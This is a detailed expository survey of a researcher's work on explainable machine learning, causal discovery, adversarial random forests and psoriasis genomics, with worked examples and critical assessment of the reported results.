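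Watson and Wright also applied the test to measurements of 13,064 genes in 94 breast tumours. It identified 660 of 2,609 groups of genes as helping to distinguish an aggressive type of tumour, while two standard methods identified 137 and 74. Many of the top results came from earlier cancer studies, which is encouraging. But the high count is surprising, because a conditional test should be harder to pass than the standard ones. Nobody knows how many of the 660 are correct. It is hard to make good knockoffs of 13,064 genes from 94 samples, and Watson and Wright warn that the error rates do not hold if the knockoffs are poor.

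They released the method as a free software package, cpi. *Conditional independence testing* (2019) proposes another test that compares the errors of two predictions, and cites theirs as related work. The CPI largely meets Watson's demand for error rates, but only for a variable's importance across all patients, so it cannot explain why the model diagnosed Jack.

### Bert, Ernie and the Shapley value

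Watson's other new method in the thesis does explain single predictions. It starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Researchers now use it to divide a model's prediction among its input variables. Suppose a model puts the average patient's risk of death at 10%. For one patient, entering only her age raises the prediction to 20%, entering only her blood pressure raises it to 14%, and entering both raises it to 30%. If age comes first, each variable adds 10 points. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 4 and age adds 16. The Shapley value is the average over all orders, which is 13 points for age and 7 for blood pressure. For d variables, the value of variable j is

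φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

S runs through every group of variables that excludes j, and |S| is the group's size. The payoff v(S) is how far the average prediction moves when the variables in S have the patient's values and the rest vary. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before j. This is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole difference, a variable that never changes the payoff gets nothing, variables that always contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares from two games can be added together.

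The rule doesn't specify whom to compare the patient with. SHAP uses the average of the whole dataset. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) lets the user choose a comparison group, such as people of the same age who got the result she wants. The user tries several groups, and the method keeps the explanation under which her best action has the highest expected reward, given her beliefs and preferences. Watson adds this as a fifth condition, which he calls rationality. His proof that the method satisfies this condition is nearly circular, because it assumes that any group with a lower expected reward was the wrong one.

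He illustrates the method with data on 442 diabetes patients and a model that predicts how far the disease will progress in a year. Bert and Ernie are high-risk patients with identical records. Bert can't imagine life without bread and pasta, while Ernie eats meat at every meal. Each could try a low-fat diet, which is slightly better for losing weight, or a low-carbohydrate diet, which also lowers blood pressure. Bert values success at 5 on the low-fat diet but only 1 on the other, and failure at −1 and −6. Ernie's values are the reverse. Watson gives them these explanations of the same prediction:

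| Contribution to predicted progression | Bert | Ernie |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 95 | 43 |
| Blood pressure | 29 | 67 |
| Eight other variables together | 22 | 19 |
| Total | 146 | 129 |

The totals differ because the method compares the two men with different groups, though Watson does not specify the groups. Bert learns that his weight matters most, which points to the low-fat diet, and Ernie learns that his blood pressure matters most. Ordinary Shapley values would have emphasized weight for both men.

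The example shows that two explanations of one prediction can both be correct, but it does not show that either man needed his explanation. Watson's calculation gives the same chance of success whichever diet a patient chooses. Bert therefore prefers the low-fat diet whether or not it works, and no explanation could change his preference.

A better argument for the method is the example of Ruth, a loan applicant. A model gives her a 73% chance of success, just below the 74% she needs but above the average of 70%. Ordinary Shapley values would explain why she did better than average, which doesn't help her. Compared with similar applicants who succeeded, she has asked for a loan about twice as long, and this counts against her, though the size of the loan does not. Her age counts against her even more, but she cannot change that, so she should ask for a shorter loan.

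Watson considers the objection that users will search until they find the explanation they wanted. He replies that there may be no one in the group they choose, that results from a very small group would fail a severe test, and that users have to declare their choices, so others can criticise them. The second reply is the strongest, but the method does not yet include such tests, and one of his own examples shows why it needs them. In it, a young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. As with Alice and the bank, Watson prefers the explanation that makes racial bias look more probable because it raises the expected value of suing, which is not evidence that the program is biased.

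### Necessary and sufficient reasons

People also explain decisions by giving conditions, as when a bank says that low savings were enough to rule someone out. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, argue that all successful explanations are built from conditions of this kind. Watson and Gultchin were joint first authors, with Floridi and Ankur Taly of Google. For a condition c and a model's output y, they define two probabilities:

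- Sufficiency is P(y | c), the chance of the output when the condition holds.
- Necessity is P(c | y), the chance that the condition holds when the output occurs.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 loan applicants, including 27 of the 30 with low savings. Low savings are then 90% sufficient for refusal (27/30) but only about 68% necessary (27/40), because 13 people were refused for other reasons. If ten applicants with good savings asked for very long loans and the model refused nine of them, one condition or the other would cover 36 of the 40 refusals, or 90%.

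Watson and colleagues use these measures to show that several popular tools are all based on sufficiency. The payoff v(S) in a Shapley value measures how sufficient a group of variables is. Anchors searches for simple rules that are sufficient for a prediction. Counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they could change to get a different result, search for the smallest change that is sufficient for it. Watson and colleagues also express the computer scientist Judea Pearl's probability that a cause was necessary in these terms, as the sufficiency of the cause's absence for the opposite outcome.

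Their own tool, LENS, searches for the smallest or least demanding sets of conditions that are sufficient to a chosen degree, and reports how many cases they cover together. On 100 credit applications with a target of 90% sufficiency, LENS always met the target, while Anchors missed it 14% of the time. Sets of variables chosen by LENS were also more sufficient than sets of the same size chosen by SHAP. This second result is less impressive because SHAP does not search for sufficient sets.

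LENS checks every possible set of variables, so it becomes impractical when there are many. Watson and colleagues call this an advantage, since people cannot follow explanations with many parts. They suggest combining details into larger units. For example, they reduced emails to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject, before explaining why a filter marked them as spam. This works well for emails, but the parts of a medical scan are harder to define.

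Watson later returned to Pearl's version of these probabilities, which concerns what would have happened otherwise, such as the chance that a smoker with cancer would have stayed healthy without smoking. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study causes that act partly by chance. Hidden common causes usually make such a probability impossible to calculate exactly, so Watson and Beckers calculate its highest and lowest possible values. They prove that allowing for chance does not narrow this range by itself. Further assumptions can narrow it, for example that no hidden factor ever makes cancer certain.

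### The confounder blanket

Explaining a disease, unlike explaining a model, requires knowing what causes what. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer this from data. It is difficult because two variables may be related only through a confounder, a common cause of both. Standard methods look for confounders by testing many combinations of the other variables, and each added variable doubles the number of combinations. *Causal Discovery Under a Confounder Blanket* (Watson and Silva, 2022) presents a method that avoids this search. Watson extended the method in 2026.

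They divide the variables into a few foreground variables, whose effects on one another researchers want to learn, and a larger set of background variables already known to come first. For example, inherited genes come before protein levels in the blood. The method always takes all the background variables into account at once, in the hope that together they cover any confounders like a blanket. It does not try to work out how the background variables are related.

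To decide whether X causes Y, it looks for a background variable W that meets two conditions. W must still help to predict Y when all the other background variables are known, and it must stop helping once X is known too. In symbols, with A for the background and any other variables known not to be effects of X or Y,

if W ⊥̸ Y | A∖{W} and W ⊥ Y | (A∖{W}) ∪ {X}, then X causes Y,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and ⊥̸ means that it is not. The cause may be indirect.

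For example, a gene variant Z might raise the level of a protein X, which in turn raises cholesterol, Y. People with the variant would tend to have higher cholesterol. Among people with the same protein level, however, the variant would not help predict cholesterol, because it acts only through the protein. Under the rule, this pattern implies that X causes Y. If a hidden factor raised both protein and cholesterol, and the protein had no effect on cholesterol, the variant would not predict cholesterol and the rule would not apply. A second rule can show that Y does not cause X without proving that X causes Y. Under a third, neither causes the other if X and Y are independent given A.

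Watson and Silva prove that the method never draws a false conclusion if its assumptions hold and it has perfect information about which variables are independent. They also prove that no other method limited to the same kinds of question can always do better. However, it sometimes gives no answer where a full search would. With real data, the method has to estimate which variables are independent. It fits models of X with and without Y, and of Y with and without X, on many random halves of the data, and counts how often each background variable drops out of the models or enters them. Watson and Silva set a limit on the expected number of mistakes in this step, much as Watson had demanded for explanations.

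Watson and Silva tested the method with 100 background variables on three kinds of simulated cases: X caused Y, neither caused the other, or a hidden confounder made the question unanswerable. It did well in all three. One competing method missed more real causes, even though it was given the information that Y did not cause X, and took about five times as long. Another more often reported causes that did not exist. With six foreground variables, the new method was more accurate on average than two well-known algorithms in nearly all settings. But they scored only the pairs for which a method gave an answer, which favours methods that leave uncertain pairs unanswered, and the new method often gave no answer in dense networks.

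They also studied six yeast genes, using genetic markers from 112 strains as the background. Every causal link they found also appears in a network that other researchers had inferred. That network includes loops, in which genes affect each other in turn, but Watson and Silva assume there are none. The agreement is reassuring, but both results come from statistical analyses, and an experiment that altered the genes would be stronger evidence.

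Weak links can lead to wrong results. If the variant barely affects the protein but the protein strongly affects cholesterol, cholesterol may predict the protein so well that the variant seems to add nothing. The method could then wrongly identify cholesterol as a cause of the protein. Watson and Silva hope that a large background will contain at least some strong links.

A mistake about which variables come first is more serious, because more data will not correct it. Suppose that Y causes X, and X causes W, but a researcher has wrongly put W in the background. W helps to predict Y, but stops helping once X is known, so a researcher who follows the rule will wrongly conclude that X causes Y. The researcher cannot detect the mistake from the data, because a chain from W through X to Y produces the same pattern of independence as a chain in the other direction. Inherited genes are a safe background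 because nothing that happens later in life changes them. Hospital records are riskier, because a symptom recorded at the first visit may be the effect of a disease that began years before.

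## King's College London since 2022: generative forests, genomics and causal discovery

Watson moved to the Department of Informatics at King's College London in September 2022. His university profile links him to two research groups, one on medical data and one on AI in social and economic settings. His doctoral students have included Matthew Shorvon, Jordan Penn and Samuel Goring. He is an associate editor of the journal *Philosophy & Technology* and has kept a link with his old centre at Queen Mary.

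Most of his earlier methods explain supervised models, but at King's he has worked more on unsupervised learning. In May 2025 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, gave him a New Investigator Award to establish a research group on "probabilistic reasoning with circuits for safe and explainable artificial intelligence". The funding totals over £1.2 million across three researchers with separate projects, according to King's College London's *Scientists scoop prestigious New Investigator Awards* (2025).

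A probabilistic circuit describes a whole dataset using sums and products. Suppose 70% of patients have a mild form of a disease and 30% have a severe form. In the mild form, 20% of patients have a fever and 50% have a cough. In the severe form, 80% have a fever and 90% have a cough. Suppose also that the two symptoms are independent within each form. The chance that a patient has both is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 29%. Replacing the figures for cough with 1 gives the chance of a fever, with or without a cough, which is 38%. The same circuit can answer many such questions exactly, which neural networks that generate data generally cannot do.

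Watson hopes that circuits will "bring unsupervised machine learning into the 2020s", for example by finding groups of similar patients in hospital data. The project aims to avoid labels for race and class, which can bias a model, and to add noise that hides individual patients. Leaving out the labels may not prevent this bias, because variables such as postcode can indicate race.

### Adversarial random forests

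Watson already had a way to build such a circuit. *Adversarial Random Forests for Density Estimation and Generative Modeling* (2022) turns the random forest into a generative model, which learns the distribution of a dataset and can produce new records resembling it. He wrote the paper with Jan Kapar, Kristin Blesch and Marvin Wright, all at the Leibniz Institute in Bremen. They released it shortly before he moved to King's, and it appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2023.

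Suppose a dataset has 100 patients, of whom 50 are young with low blood pressure and 50 are old with high blood pressure. The method then works like this:

1. It shuffles each column separately to make 100 false records. The ages and blood pressures are still realistic, but they no longer go together, so about half the false patients are young with high blood pressure or old with low.
2. It trains a random forest to tell real records from false ones. Here the forest can be right about 75% of the time, because it can recognise the odd combinations but not the other false records.
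3. It makes new false records from the leaves, the groups of records at the ends of the trees' branches. It picks a leaf with a probability equal to its share of the real patients, then draws an age and a blood pressure separately from the real patients in that leaf. The odd combinations disappear.
4. It trains another forest on the real records and the new false ones. If this forest still beats chance, the method returns to step 3 with the new forest's leaves. Otherwise it stops.

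If no forest can tell the two kinds apart, the variables should be roughly independent within each leaf. The method can then describe each variable separately there, with a bell curve cut off at the leaf's edges for numbers and a table of proportions for categories. With B trees, the estimated probability density of a record x is

q(x) = (1/B) Σ_ℓ w_ℓ ∏ⱼ q_ℓ(xⱼ),

where the sum covers the leaves into which x falls, w_ℓ is leaf ℓ's share of the real records in its tree, and q_ℓ(xⱼ) is the density of variable j in that leaf. This is a sum of products, like the example of fever and cough. To invent a patient, the method picks a tree and a leaf at random and draws each variable from its curve or table.

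The method is named after generative adversarial networks, which train one network to generate data and another to detect the generated data, but it trains only the detector, a forest whose leaves it reuses to generate data. Watson and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true distribution as the amount of data grows, if the distribution is smooth and the forest meets some technical conditions. They concede that the method shifts the difficulty of describing many variables at once to training the forest, since strongly related variables may require very deep trees or many rounds.

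To compare the method with five deep generative models, they made synthetic copies of five public datasets, trained several ordinary classifiers on each copy and tested the classifiers on real records.

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on real data | On the forest's data | On the best rival's data | Forest's time | Fastest rival's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 3 s | 115 s |
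| Census | 92.2% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 53 s | 1,815 s |
| Covertype | 89.5% | 70.7% | 69.8% | 104 s | 4,882 s |
| Credit | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 32 s | 3,848 s |
| Intrusion | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 68 s | 4,306 s |

The forest was the most accurate on three datasets, but only by about a percentage point or less. Its speed is more impressive: on average it was over 60 times faster than the next fastest method, even though it ran on ten ordinary processor cores and the other methods ran on graphics processors. On the credit data, the two methods with higher accuracy appear to have missed the rare class entirely, so their 99.8% accuracy means little. The competing methods date from 2019 to 2022, and newer ones may do better.

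The covertype result shows that the best synthetic data in a comparison can still be a poor substitute for real data. The method is also unsuited to images. On handwritten digits, the detecting forest still had an accuracy of about 65% after five rounds, with little improvement afterwards. The rounds are not guaranteed to end, so the free software stops by default when a round brings no improvement. According to its manual, R Documentation's *adversarial_rf*, a single round is often enough.

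Hospitals might use synthetic records to share data without exposing patients, but Watson and colleagues warn that the balance between privacy and usefulness can be unpredictable. In their experiments, a leaf could contain as few as two real records, and a synthetic patient drawn from such a leaf might closely resemble the real ones. This is presumably one reason the 2025 project includes added noise.

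### Missing values and smaller forests

Because the forest describes all the variables together, it can also fill gaps in a dataset. Golchian, Kapar and colleagues, including Watson and Wright, use it this way in *Missing Value Imputation with Adversarial Random Forests* (2025). If a patient's blood pressure is missing, the method keeps the leaves that fit her other values and gives more weight to those where such values are common. It can then fill the gap with an average, or draw several plausible values so that later analyses account for the uncertainty.

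In simulations, the new method's average error was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the popular program MissForest and 1.47 for values picked at random. When Golchian and colleagues drew 20 values for each missing entry, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value a median of 95.0% of the time. The standard method, MICE with predictive mean matching, did about as well (94.9%), was more consistent across settings, and took 4 seconds, compared with 14 for the new method. The new method often performed poorly when 40% of values were missing, but did better than the other methods on some nonlinear data. On skewed data with nonlinear effects, nearly every method failed.

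*Autoencoding Random Forests* (2025), by Binh Duc Vu (King's), Wright, Watson and colleagues, uses forests to compress data. An autoencoder reduces each record to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the record from them. Most autoencoders are neural networks. The researchers instead start from a trained forest and count two records as similar if many trees put them in the same leaf, especially a leaf with few records. They then calculate a few coordinates for each record that preserve these similarities as well as possible. To rebuild a record, they average the values of its nearest neighbours. Compared with four neural autoencoders on 20 datasets, the method had the lowest average error on 12.

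They also tried it on gene activity in mouse brain cells, where technical differences between laboratories make results hard to combine. They reduced 5,000 genes to 64 numbers using 2,874 cells from one study, then passed 1,590 cells from another study through the same autoencoder, after which the two sets of cells looked more alike. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method rebuilds every new cell by averaging neighbours from the first study, which would tend to make the studies look alike even if the differences between them were real.

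Vu and Watson (2026), in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, ask how fast a forest learns. They prove that, for a certain class of patterns, the expected squared error of an idealised forest shrinks in proportion to

N^(−s/(s+1)),

where N is the number of records and s measures how smooth the pattern is. If s is 1, for example, halving the error takes four times as much data. No method can achieve a faster rate for every pattern in the class. The proof assumes that a limited number of further splits always captures a fixed share of the main structure still to be learned. This excludes some simple cases, including patterns in which a few variables each add their own separate effect.

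The theory suggests that a forest's most important information lies in a few main directions, so Vu and Watson train a small neural network to reproduce them. At 10 kilobytes, roughly a thousandth of the original size, these networks had the best average rank of seven compression methods over 18 datasets. They usually lost little accuracy, but on bicycle rental data the share of variation explained fell from 94% to 68%. Vu and Watson acknowledge that the compressed model is also harder to interpret, since a person can read rules off a tree but not off a neural network.

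### Finding causes faster

The confounder blanket method from Watson's time at University College London accounts for every background variable in every test, which is slow when there are thousands of genetic markers. *Causal ASCEND* (Asiedu and Watson, 2026), which Watson wrote with his King's collaborator Stephen Asiedu, replaces the full background with short lists. For each foreground variable, such as a gene's activity, the algorithm keeps a list of its nearest known causes. To test whether X causes Y, it considers only the variables on the lists for X and Y, and it updates the lists as it finds new causes. Asiedu and Watson prove that these lists are sufficient under the usual assumptions of causal discovery.

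In simulations with up to 50 background variables, ASCEND was between 27 and more than 5,000 times faster than the older confounder blanket method. In one case, ASCEND finished in 0.27 seconds, while the older method had not finished after an hour. ASCEND also gave an answer for 99% of pairs of variables, while the older method left 26% unresolved on average.

Asiedu and Watson then compared ASCEND with GENIE3, a widely used program that uses random forests to infer from gene activity which genes regulate which. They simulated 20 background and 15 foreground variables under 12 conditions, running each condition 50 times. They scored the methods by F1, which combines the share of claimed links that are real with the share of real links found, and ranges from 0 to 1. With 2,000 samples, strong signals and few links, ASCEND scored 0.59 and took 0.4 seconds, while GENIE3 scored 0.36 and took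 149 seconds. ASCEND also gave the direction of each link, which GENIE3 does not, and was right 77% of the time.

The comparison favours ASCEND because it had information on which variables came first, and because the score counted indirect causes, which ASCEND is designed to find. Even so, its lead was small in dense networks, at 0.20 against 0.18 with weaker signals and 1,000 samples. Across dense networks, it got only 58% to 65% of directions right, where guessing would get 50%. On another measure, based on ranking all possible links from most to least likely, GENIE3 did better when links were few and signals weak (0.77 against 0.72).

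A broader test included greedy equivalence search, an older causal method. ASCEND was more precise but missed more real links, and the two had similar F1 scores on the runs that both completed. About 57% of the links ASCEND reported were real, and this share did not rise as samples grew from hundreds to tens of thousands. Asiedu and Watson present this as stability, but it also means that a biologist using the same settings could not make a reported link more trustworthy by collecting more data. The confounder blanket method was less precise, at under 40%, despite leaving more pairs unresolved.

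They also applied ASCEND to 200 inbred lines of fruit fly, with genetic variants as the background and the 250 genes whose activity varied most as the foreground. It found 880 links with a direction and 61 without. Several of the genes with the most apparent effects belong to the fly's immune system. GNBP-like3, which helps to detect fungi, had the most, with 51 downstream genes. The grouping makes biological sense, but the directions are less convincing. Metchnikowin, a peptide that attacks microbes, had 48 downstream genes, but one would expect it near the end of an immune response. Its apparent effects may therefore be due to some other cause.

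Yeast provides a better check because biologists have tested many of its gene links by experiment. On 150 yeast genes with 298 known direct links, 35% of the direct links ASCEND predicted were among the known ones, compared with 17% and 13% for two other causal methods. When Asiedu and Watson included indirect links, the figure for ASCEND was 22%. Some of the other predictions may be real links that nobody has recorded yet, but a laboratory would have to test several candidates for each one it confirmed.

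Watson also contributed to a 2025 paper on counterfactuals for language model agents, AI systems that act by producing text. The paper proposes asking how the meaning of an agent's action would have differed, because comparing individual words can be misleading.

### Psoriasis

Watson first analysed psoriasis data at Queen Mary and published papers on the disease in 2017 and 2018. A much larger study, *Transcriptomic profiling and machine learning uncover gene signatures of psoriasis endotypes* (Rider, Grantham and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Communications Medicine* in January 2026. Watson is a joint first author, along with Ashley Rider of Newcastle University. Michael Barnes, who had hired Watson at Queen Mary, is one of the senior authors. According to Newcastle University's *New gene discovery paves way for tailored psoriasis treatments* (2026), the Medical Research Council funded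 the work, and other researchers can explore the results through a public website.

The team recruited 146 patients with moderate to severe psoriasis at six British centres between 2015 and 2018. All were about to start adalimumab or ustekinumab, drugs that block different immune signals. The team took samples before treatment and over the next 12 weeks. They measured gene activity in 400 skin and 318 blood samples from a first group of 89 patients, then checked the skin results in 276 samples from the other 57.

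With about 20,000 genes and so few patients, testing each gene separately would produce many false alarms. Rider and colleagues therefore used two methods to group genes whose activity rose and fell together. They compared these groups with the patients' characteristics and with a standard score for the severity of psoriasis over the whole body. They also trained a model to predict the score from the groups, and used SHAP to find which groups and genes mattered most.

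In affected skin, the activity of 4,108 genes was associated with severity, mostly in the same way for both drugs. About 60% of these genes were less active when the disease was worse, and some of them may help restrain inflammation. Using the model, the team identified nine genes, four of them more active in severe disease and five less active. Another 14 genes were less active in the unaffected skin of heavier patients and in the affected skin of patients with worse psoriasis, which suggests a biological link between obesity and psoriasis. In blood, the team found genes associated with severity only among patients taking adalimumab. They think this drug affects the whole body more than ustekinumab does, which would fit its higher risk of infection.

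They also report that two inherited immune gene types are associated with more severe psoriasis before treatment. The direction of this result is unclear because the related pattern of gene activity was strongest in people who carried both types but weaker in patients with more severe disease (r = −0.28).

On patients left out of training, the best models explained about half the variation in severity. A simpler linear model did nearly as well. The team used both groups of patients to build the models, so it had no separate group left to test the nine genes on. The use of SHAP is surprising, because Watson had criticised it for giving no error rates. The paper gives error rates for the model's predictions, but these do not show how likely SHAP is to pick the wrong genes, especially when many genes are active together.

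In King's College London's *AI-enabled gene discovery opens door to personalised psoriasis treatment* (2026), Watson says the team can now group psoriasis into several subtypes "as a prerequisite for better treatment", but the study does not show which drug a doctor should prescribe. The team had calculated that 40 patients would be enough to find genes associated with response to treatment, but the published results are mainly about severity, which doctors can already judge by examining the skin. Doctors chose the drugs as part of ordinary care rather than at random, so differences between the two groups of patients might explain some of the differences between the drugs. The blood results also need checking in other patients. A useful clinical test would have to predict, before treatment starts, which patients will benefit from which drug.
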